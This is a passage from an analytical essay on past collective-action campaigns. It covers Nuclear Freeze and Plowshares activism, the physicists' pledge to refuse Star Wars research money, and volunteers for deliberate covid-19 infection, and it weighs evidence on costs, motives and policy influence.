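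Nepstad found some support for this explanation by comparing countries. American groups faced more repression than those in Europe and Australia but had less trouble establishing themselves, which she attributes partly to their communities. Nepstad and a co-author also compared the movement's European branches and found that the Swedish branch could not sustain its resistance, while part of the British branch made measurable progress towards disarmament. But these are only a few countries, and they differ in religion, law and politics as well as in living arrangements. This evidence also has the same problem as the Freedom Summer evidence, since the most committed people may be the ones who choose to live together.

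Faith also helped activists keep going when they weren't succeeding. In *Disciples and Dissenters* (2004), Erickson Nepstad argues that religious movements may not choose their methods solely for their effectiveness. Plowshares members saw themselves as bearing moral witness, which means acting rightly in public whatever the result. Someone with that aim does not need p to be large, or even positive, and has no reason to give up when a president wins re-election. But this also means a group can keep using a tactic that isn't working.

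### What the campaigns did with fear

People were afraid before the campaigns reached them. In an essay on ZNetwork, a former supporter of the Freeze remembers hearing Reagan say "limited nuclear war" and then reading enough about nuclear weapons for a master's degree. Others tried not to think about the danger, which was enormous and abstract, and there was nothing obvious for one person to do.

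Doctors made the danger easier to picture. Speakers from Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American medical group, described what a single bomb would do to the city where they were talking, including the burns and crushed hospitals. They then pointed out how few specialist burn beds the whole country had. Audiences could follow this without learning about missile accuracy, and a local doctor was hard to dismiss as a Soviet sympathiser. In November 1983, 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film that told a similar story about a nuclear attack.

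The Freeze gave frightened people a modest next step. Campaigners could win a town's vote in one evening, and each win suggested that more were possible. This fits the survey research in which people who believed their group could succeed were more willing to act. But the success was partly an illusion, because winning a vote in Vermont did not stop any warheads from being built.

The Greenham women made the fear of nuclear war personal by hanging photographs of their children on the fence, and sometimes by dressing in black and wailing in mourning for children whom a future war would kill. They also had a physical target, which campaigns against existential risk often lack. The missiles were going to a particular base, behind a fence that people could hold, climb or cut, and protesters could easily blame the government that had agreed to take them.

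It is hard to tell how much of the turnout came from fear of nuclear weapons, since some marchers may have been moved more by anger about jobs. Unemployment in the United States rose from 7.2 per cent in December 1980 to 10.8 per cent two years later, while Reagan cut social programmes and increased the military budget. Peterson thinks this did much to turn people towards the Freeze, and the theme of the New York rally was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs".

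### The case that protest moved Reagan

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner makes a detailed case that the protesters influenced Reagan's policy, drawing partly on interviews with his officials. The officials were worried enough about the Freeze to set up a group to counter it, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran the group and told each member to make at least four public appearances within 30 days. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

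Wittner argues that the Freeze influenced policy. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, and Congress eventually paid for 50. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) reports that when Congress held up the money in December 1982, it was the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons programme. Members of Congress wanted progress on arms control in return for their votes, so the administration opened talks on long-range missiles and became more flexible in them. The Freeze was not solely responsible for the cut in MX missiles, because a separate campaign lobbied against them for five years.

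In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option" for missiles in Europe, under which the Soviet Union would scrap its intermediate-range missiles and the United States would not deploy the new ones it was building. Some officials later said they had expected Moscow to refuse, which would let the deployment go ahead while the public blamed the Soviets. One of them joked to a British campaigner that the idea came from the protesters' banners.

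In February 1987, however, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to negotiate about these missiles separately from the dispute over missile defence. According to notes of a Politburo meeting that month, he told colleagues that this would be their response to public opinion around the world. Reagan could hardly withdraw an offer he had been making for years, and his secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote that a reversal would be "political dynamite". In December 1987 the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated the whole class of missiles, including those at Greenham. If Wittner is right, protest had pushed the administration into making the offer for show and then made it too embarrassing to withdraw.

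This is better evidence than movements usually have. McFarlane and Shultz had no reason to flatter protesters, and what Gorbachev said in a private meeting is more convincing than his public thanks to peace groups. But the zero option came before the Freeze had much national support and only ten weeks after the first women reached Greenham. Reagan linked the proposal to demonstrations and opinion in Western Europe. The European movement as a whole therefore has a much stronger claim to credit for it than the American petition or any one camp.

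### Strength, Gorbachev and Reagan's own beliefs

George Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, gave the opposite account in 1992. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said, and claimed that peace through strength had worked. On this view, the Soviet Union gave up its missiles because NATO deployed its own. NATO's 1979 plan had combined deployment with an offer to negotiate, and the missiles arrived in late 1983 despite enormous protests. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, the West would have had less to trade in 1987.

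Wittner answers that Gorbachev and several of his advisers denied being intimidated by American weapons. That is weak evidence, since few leaders would admit to being frightened into a deal. A better objection is that many of the officials who believed most firmly in military strength did not want the treaty. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote that she had accepted the zero option hoping that the Soviets never would.

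Peterson gives more credit to Reagan. In 1945, while still an actor, Reagan had belonged to a group that called for the abolition of atomic weapons, and he still hoped for this as president. He opposed a freeze partly because he wanted large cuts, and thought that building more weapons first would get the Soviets to agree to them. If so, he may have needed a willing partner more than protesters. But despite his hope for abolition, he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In late 1983, as protests filled European cities, he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue he might go and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Protest probably gave him a political reason to pursue something he already wanted and most of his advisers did not.

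Gorbachev's leadership is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Reagan had been making conciliatory speeches since January 1984, but the breakthroughs came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Wittner calls him a convert of the peace movement who often met its leaders and followed their advice. He also had a failing economy and his own good reasons to spend less on weapons. Even if the protesters influenced his thinking, they played no part in his becoming leader.

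The evidence supports the claim that protest influenced Reagan's language and his willingness to hold talks. Protest also plausibly influenced the terms of the INF Treaty, mainly through European governments that feared their own voters. The timing depended on Gorbachev. Specialists sympathetic to Wittner's argument, which he presented at the Wilson Center, have reached a similar middle position. Two former government officials, one of them a retired arms negotiator, broadly agreed with him but disagreed on important points.

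It is harder to say whether asking many people for a little worked better than asking a few people for a lot. The historian Bradford Martin argues, in an extract published by Macmillan, that politicians could easily co-opt the Freeze because it had no militant wing. If he is right, the campaign missed out on a helpful radical flank effect. Plowshares already existed, but it was small and had other aims. The Freeze also came under attack despite its moderation. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it, which the FBI's own report did not support, and his aides discussed using the abortion issue to draw Catholic bishops away from it.

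### An attempt to put numbers on it

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a post on an online forum for effective altruists, estimates how much protest achieved in several past campaigns, including this one. Harrison gave protest 20 to 40 per cent influence over "Reagan's move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" and 5 to 15 per cent over the treaties that followed. He defined influence as the probability of an event with the protests minus its probability without them, so if the treaties had a 60 per cent chance with the protests, they would have had a 45 to 55 per cent chance without them.

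He reached these figures by reading about each case for a few hours and making a judgement. He showed no calculation, and although he called the ranges confidence intervals, they don't come from a statistical procedure. He was open about this, asked experts to correct him and disclosed that he had taken part in protests against AI. He had also looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so his numbers can't be used to estimate how often protest works.

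The first estimate has a more basic problem, because Reagan never moved towards a freeze. He always opposed one and wanted reductions instead. If the event being estimated is his change of tone and readiness to negotiate, his officials' testimony would justify a figure at the top of Harrison's range or higher. The estimate for the treaties is reasonable, but 2 per cent or 30 per cent would be too, depending on how much Gorbachev cared about Western opinion.

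The two ranges are at least plausible together if protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan. For a 20-point effect on him to produce a 5-point effect on the treaties, his change must have raised their chances by 25 points. The upper ends of the ranges imply an increase of about 38 points. But Wittner describes protest also working through Congress, European governments and Gorbachev, and if those routes are accepted, the figure for the treaties should be higher.

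Even on a generous estimate, each participant contributed very little to the treaties. If protest raised the chance of the treaties by ten percentage points, and that effect is divided equally among the 2.3 million people who signed the petition, each signature added about four chances in 100 million. Someone who valued escape from nuclear war at $1 million, and who wrongly assumed that the treaties would end the danger, would have valued their own signature at four cents. Signing cost little more than that. Nobody could justify two weeks in prison this way, and Nepstad's research suggests that most people who went to prison did not reason like this.

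### After 1984

The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan easily beat their candidate, Walter Mondale. Maar believes that this did the freeze campaign "irreparable damage". Peterson thinks the campaign had lost its force even earlier, because it was loosely organised and had no clear leaders to answer the White House. Cortright thinks claims of decline are exaggerated, because membership of allied groups kept growing and Congress later voted to cut off money for nuclear tests. But news coverage fell sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the Freeze merged with an older group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, to form what became Peace Action.

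Reagan had also adopted much of the movement's message. In 1984 he campaigned as a supporter of peace and negotiations, and people who had signed a petition out of fear could feel that the president had heard them. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th Anniversary June 12 Peace Rally* argues that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that the narrower aim of ending production was forgotten. According to an essay for the Wilson Center, Wittner found that peace movements throughout the Cold War grew when a nuclear crisis seemed close and shrank when it passed. A campaign that asks for very little can gain supporters quickly, but it gives them little reason to stay once they feel safer.

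People who had given up more were slower to leave the movement. The last cruise missiles left Greenham in 1991, but some of the women stayed for another nine years to protest against Britain's own Trident nuclear missiles. Plowshares activists were still going to prison in the 2010s.

By the early 1990s, the superpowers had stopped nuclear testing and were cutting their arsenals, which went further than the Freeze had asked. The first Bush administration also took Forsberg on as a consultant. Much of the progress on arms control has since been reversed. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A peace researcher at the University of Notre Dame (2025) warned that governments are again rebuilding and expanding their nuclear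 arsenals, and called for new movements to stop them.

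## The scientists who refused Star Wars research money

In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme aimed at shooting down nuclear missiles before they could land. It soon became known as Star Wars because many of the proposed weapons would orbit the Earth. The administration planned to spend $26 billion on it over five years. About $1.3 billion of this was for universities, according to the magazine Science for the People, and the Pentagon opened an office to attract academic researchers.

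Physics Today reported in July 1985 that two physicists at Cornell University, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund, had begun a campaign that May against taking Star Wars research grants. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started a similar petition, and the two campaigns later merged. The organisers asked scientists to withhold their work, whereas the Freeze had asked people to vote or march.

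### A judgement, a refusal and an appeal

In the wording that the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, signers call SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and encourage others to join them in the hope of persuading the public and Congress. Signers of the Illinois version objected that no defence reliable enough to protect the American population was feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race.

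Scientists could already express that opinion without giving anything up. In the month the Cornell campaign began, more than 700 of them, including 54 Nobel laureates, called on both superpowers to abandon such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). Refusing the money was meant to make the opinion harder to dismiss, but it was a costly signal only if the signers had a real chance of getting the money.

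The text also argued that scientists should refuse grants even for harmless basic research, because taking part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" while SDI's backers were looking for support in Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued that no disclaimer could cancel the endorsement that each application implied.

This was a shrewd choice of argument, judging by a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists reported in *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (Physics Today, 1986). Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many physicists who had no objection to the experiments could still object to what the money implied.

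*Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, argues that scientists crossed the boundary between science and politics in ways that challenged military research at universities but still fitted existing institutions. The pledge did this by basing a political act on a technical judgement. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Physics Today that physicists saw the idea of a foolproof shield as an insult to their scientific judgement more than to their morals. Signers did not have to be pacifists or even oppose other weapons.

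Unlike an assurance contract, the pledge bound each signer at once, even if nobody else in the department followed.

### Majorities, department by department

By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By 13 May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They claimed majorities in 59 physics "research departments", a category they defined themselves, and 57 per cent of the faculty in the 20 top-ranked departments. Growth then slowed in the United States, where the total was just over 7,000 at the start of 1988. By then, scientists in Japan, Canada and Britain had brought the worldwide figure to more than 12,000.

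The British campaign began in May 1986 with almost the same text as the Illinois petition. It reached departments at 24 universities. By early November, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in those departments had signed, according to the promoters' figures in Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* (1987). The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* notes that the signers included 22 Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

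Support for the campaign looked much stronger when counted by department than nationally. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an SDI official, believed that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and he may have been right. But a hesitant physicist at Illinois could see that 53 of 73 colleagues had signed. At Princeton the figure was 75 per cent of the physics faculty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Someone willing to sign only after half of their peers had signed would therefore join in either department if they thought of their peers as their department colleagues rather than the whole profession, where support may have been only a few per cent.

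Having many signatories probably also made signing less risky. A department is unlikely to hold a signature against a junior member when most of the senior members have signed too, and a funding agency can't easily blacklist most of a leading physics faculty. But recruiting still took effort, even with a visible majority. James Melcher, who circulated the pledge among MIT's engineers, said that every signature took at least an hour of discussion.

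The departmental figures may exaggerate support, since activists had most reason to canvass and publicise the departments where they expected to do well. But the random poll also found a majority against SDI, so selective canvassing does not fully explain the departmental majorities. Supporters of SDI formed their own group, which had only about 90 members in May 1986, half of them physicists.

### What signing cost

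At first only people eligible for SDI money could sign, which excluded those who had none to refuse, but eligible signers didn't necessarily expect a grant. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office for university research, said the vast majority of signers worked in fields that were "not germane" to the programme. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who opposed military research, also thought signing was "relatively easy" and caused most people little discomfort.

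Scientists with a prospect of SDI money stood to lose funding by refusing it. Donald Probstein, an MIT engineer and missile expert, did not believe in the project, but when he received an offer he "wasn't brave enough to turn the money down immediately", as he later admitted. He worried that his other funds would run out, but eventually refused. One Berkeley researcher applied for an SDI grant, then changed his mind and signed. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had some interest in SDI contracts, mostly specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. A signature from one of them meant much more than one from a physicist whose work had no military use, but both count equally in the published totals.

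A few people gave up more than the pledge required. Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988) profiles several, including David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job with a defence contractor in 1987, after 27 years of military research.

At government and company laboratories, staff had little say over who funded their work, so taking the pledge could have meant promising to resign. Organisers there dropped the refusal and instead wrote an open letter to Congress. By June 1986 more than 1,600 laboratory scientists had signed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*, many of them while working on SDI. They made much the same technical judgement as the academics who had refused the money. Staff at AI companies have since faced a similar choice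 between signing letters and resigning.

Refusing the money was riskier for junior academics than for senior ones. A tenured professor who turned down a grant might lose equipment and assistants but would keep their job and salary, while an assistant professor often needs grants to win tenure. Even so, an assistant professor circulated the pledge among Berkeley's computer scientists, as he recalls in the University of Auckland's *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

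Graduate students seldom apply for large grants, so they were partly promising to refuse money in the future. Signing could still limit their choice of supervisor, and students at MIT campaigned for a guarantee that nobody would lose funding for refusing military work. Research departments usually have more graduate students than professors, so judging by the totals, a smaller share of students probably signed. Students may have been more cautious, or organisers may have put more effort into recruiting professors.

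Signers also risked losing money from other military sources. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered an end to all collaboration with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The following spring Donald Hicks, the Pentagon official in charge of research contracts, said scientists were free to keep their mouths shut and "I'm also free not to give the money". The Pentagon said he was speaking hypothetically. Gary Marchant, who collected these cases for Science for the People, points out that the most effective threats would never become public, so the known cases can't show how many people kept quiet.

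### The objection from academic freedom

Critics of the pledge worried about pressure from its supporters. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about the goals of SDI but urged extreme caution in pressing colleagues over what to research and whose money to take. He argued that academics rely on one another's judgement of their work, and that extending this judgement to which causes are just harms the intellectual climate even when nobody issues a formal rule.

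In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut defended the boycott by arguing that SDI offered only imaginary protection from nuclear war and would make it more likely, because weapons in space would both threaten a first strike and invite one. Siekevitz answered Ruina more directly in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*. He wrote that research money is itself the result of political decisions, and that scientists should be free to resist that pressure and to tell other scientists that they are doing so.

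Kogut's argument explains why a scientist might sign, but not how hard they may push a colleague who disagrees. Siekevitz is right that the grants were already political, but a second source of pressure does not remove the first. Ruina's objection applies most strongly to what made the campaign effective, which was getting most of a department to sign. Once 75 per cent have signed, the remaining members stand out, and the signers include people who will vote on an untenured colleague's promotion.

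There is little sign that this pressure went far. Cornell's vice-president for research, Joseph Ballantyne, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted SDI work, and some activists there had dropped an early plan to ban it from the campus. The Tufts University faculty voted for a ban in October 1985, but the university declined to impose one. Unlike the pledge, a ban would have taken the choice away from individuals. Vera Kistiakowsky, who circulated the pledge in MIT's physics department, later saw little value in pushing it further, partly because she did not want to harass people who had already declined.

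### When other scientists will take the money

Refusing work can stop a project if the people who refuse are hard to replace. Science for the People credits 18 prominent West German scientists with stopping a proposed atomic bomb project by declaring in 1957 that they would take no part in it. If the magazine is right, such a small group could do this only because few others had the necessary expertise.

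SDI had plenty of willing researchers. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the programme's university office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 per cent of them (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). If a signer turned down a grant, the office could give it to somebody else, so the direct effect of one refusal was at most the difference between the first-choice proposal and the next. Ionson dismissed even that difference, saying that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one".

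Universities were due to receive only 5 to 10 per cent of SDI's money, so even a boycott by every academic in the country would have left most of the programme running in government laboratories and defence companies. In constant dollars, university funding from SDI rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987.

Weissman suspected that the university grants were largely meant to buy political support. If so, the boycott threatened that support. The SDI office could more easily find another applicant to run an experiment than another Nobel laureate to make the programme look respectable. Weissman said the organisers had turned the grants into "negative advertising".

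### What Congress did

In May 1986 both supporters and opponents of SDI told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge was unlikely to cripple the programme. Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". The critics hoped the pledge would slow funding in Congress, and funding did slow. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that Congress cut the administration's request for the fiscal year 1987, which began in October 1986, from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, a 27 per cent reduction. Congress cut the request for 1988 as well. These were cuts to planned growth, and SDI still had more than three times the $980 million the government had spent on such research in 1983.

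Scribner attributes the cuts to SDI's declining technical credibility and to anger in Congress over the administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Scientists helped to weaken that credibility. In 1987 a Senate report based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers concluded that an early system would stop at most 16 per cent of Soviet warheads. An APS study found that it would take at least ten years of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. Both came too late to explain the first cut. The pledge and the laboratory letter came before it and could plausibly have had some influence, but Congress was also worried about the programme's cost and its effect on arms control.

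Officials gave mixed accounts of the boycott's effect. An SDI spokesman insisted in October 1987 that it had had "absolutely no impact". Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, dismissed his opponents in 1985 as a few diehards, but a year later he said that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact". His admission is more persuasive than anything the organisers said, because it did not help his own side. Aides in Congress told Science for the People that scientists' criticism had hurt SDI, but one who worked on the issue could not say how much of the damage came from the boycott. The magazine opposed SDI, and even in its largely favourable account it conceded that measuring the effect may be impossible.

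Any influence the pledge had probably came through Congress and the press rather than public pressure. Gronlund found that fewer than half of almost 300 peace activists at a conference in Texas had heard of the pledge. In CBS News/New York Times polls, the share of Americans who thought a Star Wars system could work fell only from 62 per cent in January 1985 to 58 per cent that November, by which time the pledge had spread to many leading US physics departments.

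## Volunteers for deliberate infection with covid-19

In the spring of 2020, tens of thousands of people told 1Day Sooner, a new campaign group, that they would let doctors infect them with the covid-19 virus if it might bring a vaccine sooner. The volunteers themselves would bear most of the risk.

To test whether a vaccine works, researchers ordinarily give thousands of people either the vaccine or a dummy injection and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose every participant to the virus, so they need fewer people. Suppose they need to see 50 infections among unvaccinated participants. If 1 per cent of that group would catch the disease during an ordinary trial, they need 5,000 unvaccinated participants. In a challenge trial with a dose of virus that infects half of that group, they need 100.

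Researchers have deliberately infected volunteers to study malaria, yellow fever and other coronaviruses, according to Clinical Research News' *2000 Volunteers Urge NIH to Begin Human Challenge Trials For COVID-19* (2020). Charles Weijer, a bioethicist who opposed doing so for covid-19, notes in Cato Unbound's *SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Studies Should Not Be Permitted* (2021) that thousands of people had volunteered since the 1970s and none had died as a result. Researchers kept the risk low by using mild strains or diseases they could cure. In 2020 they had no cure for covid-19, and nobody knew its long-term effects.

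### Signing up

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) argued that challenge trials could bring vaccines into use earlier, and that each week of delay would cause many thousands of deaths. Josh Morrison, who had campaigned for living kidney donors, read an article about the idea and wondered whether anyone would do it, a colleague told the Pennsylvania news site TribLive. He co-founded 1Day Sooner in April 2020, and more than 1,000 people soon signed up on its website.

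By mid-July the total had passed 32,000. By 12 October 2020 it was more than 38,000, from 166 countries, according to Science Times' *Thousands of People Worldwide Sign up for COVID-19 Human Challenge Trials* (2020). That figure includes people who signed only to show support, so fewer than 38,000 had offered to be infected. 1Day Sooner now gives a total of over 40,000, which also covers interest in other kinds of early-stage medical research.

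Signing up to 1Day Sooner's list did not commit anyone to taking part in a trial, and most people on it could not have joined the one later held in Britain. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* (Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,911 people who had signed up by late May 2020. Only 2.3 per cent of them lived in the United Kingdom, and more than half were over 35, whereas the British trial took nobody over 30. Even if all 36 of its participants had come from the list, they would have been about one in a thousand of the people on it.

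The list was more useful for lobbying. In July 2020, 2,000 of the volunteers urged the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to start challenge trials. The volunteers could at least show that a trial would have enough recruits.

### The 36 who took part

The first covid-19 challenge trial began in March 2021 at the Royal Free Hospital in London, with money from the British government. Killingley and colleagues published the main results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers chose 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who had never had covid-19 or been vaccinated against it. They used blood tests, heart scans and chest X-rays to exclude anyone with a known risk factor for severe illness.

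Each volunteer spent at least 17 days in quarantine, three before receiving the virus and 14 after, and returned for five check-ups over the following year. Volunteers could receive up to £4,565, an amount based on the living wage and a standard formula for paying research volunteers. Divided over the 17 days of quarantine alone, that is about £270 a day.

The trial aimed to find a dose that would infect people without making them seriously ill, so that later trials could use it. It did not test a vaccine. In Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?*, a participant described lying with his head hanging off the edge of a table while researchers dripped the virus into his nose. He said it tasted "like a school science lab".

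Two of the 36 volunteers had developed antibodies between screening and exposure, so Trender and colleagues left them out. Of the other 34, 18 became infected, and none needed hospital treatment. HIC-Vac's *February 2022* (2022), a summary by a network of challenge-trial researchers, reports that 19 of all 36 volunteers were infected. Thirteen people lost their sense of smell. Ten had recovered it by the time of the summary, and the other three were improving.

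Over the following year, the infected volunteers scored lower on cognitive tests than the uninfected ones, relative to their own scores before exposure. The average gap on a task was about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 34th percentiles. None of the volunteers reported lasting problems with memory or thinking, though the researchers had not asked about these specifically. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 34 volunteers, and infection was not assigned at random. Trender and colleagues call the changes small and their clinical importance unclear.

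### Who signed up, and why

Critics had feared that challenge trials would attract people who were reckless or short of money. Marsh and colleagues compared the 1,911 sign-ups with 999 members of an American survey panel. They did not match the two groups person by person, but in comparing personality and attitudes to risk they adjusted for age, gender, education, income and country. The percentages below are unadjusted:

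| | People who signed up | Survey panel |
|---|---|---|
| Had given blood | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| Had given significant amounts to charity | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Had joined a bone-marrow donor register | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Had registered to donate organs after death | 85.8% | 47.4% |
| Said they had donated a kidney or part of their liver | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Had an income below the US poverty line | 11.8% | 23.0% |

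When asked to pick their top three reasons for volunteering, 96 per cent of the sign-ups chose helping others and potentially saving lives, and only 4 per cent chose the money. The sign-ups also scored much higher than the panel on a personality scale that measures honesty and unwillingness to exploit people.

The figure for living organ donors in the panel is implausibly high, as Marsh and colleagues acknowledge. Some panel members must have answered carelessly, which makes the other comparisons less reliable too. Morrison was a co-author, and 1Day Sooner's budget determined the sample size. Only a quarter of the invited sign-ups completed the survey, and they may have been the keenest.

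Even so, the results make it unlikely that poverty drove most people to sign up. They do not show whether money would have mattered in a real trial, because no trial was recruiting or paying volunteers at the time. Marsh and colleagues accept that payment might have attracted different people. In most earlier research on healthy volunteers for medical studies, money was the main motive, though usually alongside others.

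The survey provides less evidence on whether the volunteers understood the danger. On a general questionnaire about risk, they were less willing than the panel to take chances with their health and safety, and more willing to take social and recreational risks. They do not seem reckless, but people who are generally careful can still be wrong about a new virus. The published results do not include what the volunteers thought about the risks of covid-19 itself, and in early 2020 there was no scientific consensus to check their answers against.

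Some of these people would probably have withdrawn before a real trial began, as some applicants to Freedom Summer did. Marsh and colleagues note that only a fraction of people who join bone-marrow registers go on to donate. The survey is good evidence about who offers to take a risk, but weaker evidence about who would go through with it.

### Why the offer appealed

Nearly half of the people who signed up said they felt helpless and that volunteering was a way to do something positive. Governments were mostly asking people to stay at home for an unknown length of time, whereas a challenge trial involved one definite act, and most participants could expect to go home within about three weeks. Hunger strikers also risk their health, but usually without knowing when the fast will end.

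The organisers also limited the risk by accepting only people whose estimated chance of dying of covid-19 was no higher than that of a healthy 30-year-old, which they put at 1 in 250,000. This estimate came from data on the whole population, including people who never caught the virus, so the risk to someone deliberately infected was higher. People could still use the estimate to weigh the risk. *Young San Diegans willing to be exposed to coronavirus* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) quotes a 37-year-old on 1Day Sooner's register who called it "a calculated risk".

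In interviews for *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*, some people who would have taken part thought the trial might be safer than ordinary life, and preferred to catch the virus under medical supervision at a time they had chosen. Others thought taking part would be exciting and make a good story. In Olson's inequality, medical care lowered C, and the story was a small private reward.

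The possible benefit was also unusually easy to picture. 1Day Sooner estimated that having one more good vaccine a day earlier could save up to 1,250 lives. If a trial with 100 participants achieved that, each person's share would be 12.5 lives. Even with only a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, each person's expected share would be an eighth of a life, in return for a tiny risk of death and a few weeks in a hospital room.

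That calculation leaves out the other people on the list. A researcher with tens of thousands of names can replace almost anyone who drops out, just as the SDI office could give a grant to another applicant if someone turned it down. Any one volunteer therefore made much less difference than an equal share of the result. But few people probably thought about it this way, and the trial did need somebody to turn up.

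### Whether consent is enough

Weijer's main objection was that doctors have duties of their own, which a volunteer's consent does not remove. He imagines a woman who offers her heart to a brilliant covid-19 researcher in need of a transplant. She understands that she will die, and her gift might save many lives, but no surgeon may accept it. In his view, a doctor who infects a healthy person without having a reliable treatment breaks the same duty of care.

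The heart donor example shows that there is a limit to the risk a doctor may impose on someone who accepts it, but not whether a covid-19 trial would exceed that limit. The heart donor is certain to die. Surgeons already remove kidneys from healthy people who want to help someone else, although the operation carries a small risk of death and has no medical benefit for the donor. The disagreement is about where the limit lies, and choosing participants carefully can make the risk of a covid-19 trial very small.

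The objection that nobody knew the risk is harder to answer. *Back to WHAT?*, an article from 2020, argued that even covid-19 researchers could not justifiably take part, because they too were ignorant of the long-term effects. A defender can reasonably reply that people may accept an unknown risk if they understand that it is unknown. But the cognitive results show that the worry had some basis, since in March 2021 nobody could have told the volunteers to expect measurably lower test scores a year later. In *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, Chiu and Hampshire (2025) maintain that no participant suffered a long-term harm they could notice, and that the ethical review was unusually thorough.

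Payment raises a different problem, since a large fee may tempt poor people to ignore their doubts, while a small one gives them very little for weeks of their time. A viewpoint in JAMA Internal Medicine called the pay for covid-19 challenge trials "suspiciously high", according to a summary on an NHS website. In a 2025 open letter promoted by 1Day Sooner (2025), 64 experts disputed the idea that payment amounts to undue influence. The British fee was closer to compensation for lost time than to payment for risk, but someone on a low income might still have found it hard to refuse.

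Some critics would accept a risk to volunteers only if it brought a real benefit. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that there must be some expectation that people will actually get a vaccine sooner, not just that a trial could make this possible. AVAC's *Statement on Human Challenge Studies for COVID-19 Vaccine Development*, from a group of health advocacy organisations, found no ethical justification for the trials without detailed evidence that they would speed up vaccine development.

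### Too late for the first vaccines

The critics were right about speed for the first vaccines. Before researchers can test a vaccine this way, they have to manufacture a pure and stable supply of the virus, then raise the dose step by step in small groups until it reliably infects people without making them very ill. Weijer estimated that this work would take 12 to 18 months, and an NIH report that the Los Angeles Times cited in July 2020 said one to two years.

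Vaccine developers moved faster than that. They began testing a vaccine in people in March 2020, the same month Eyal and colleagues made their proposal, and by November ordinary trials had shown that two vaccines worked. The British volunteers began receiving the virus in March 2021, when 12 vaccines were already in use somewhere in the world, and they were only helping to find the dose of virus needed to infect people.

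Marsh and colleagues blame ethical concerns for part of the delay. But the formal ethics review of the British trial ran from December 2020 to February 2021, so even instant approval would have come after the first vaccine results. Earlier official support might have saved more time. But to beat the ordinary trials, researchers would have had to fit at least a year's preparation and a vaccine test into less than eight months. They would still have needed large trials to look for rare side effects, which a trial of 100 healthy young people cannot reveal.

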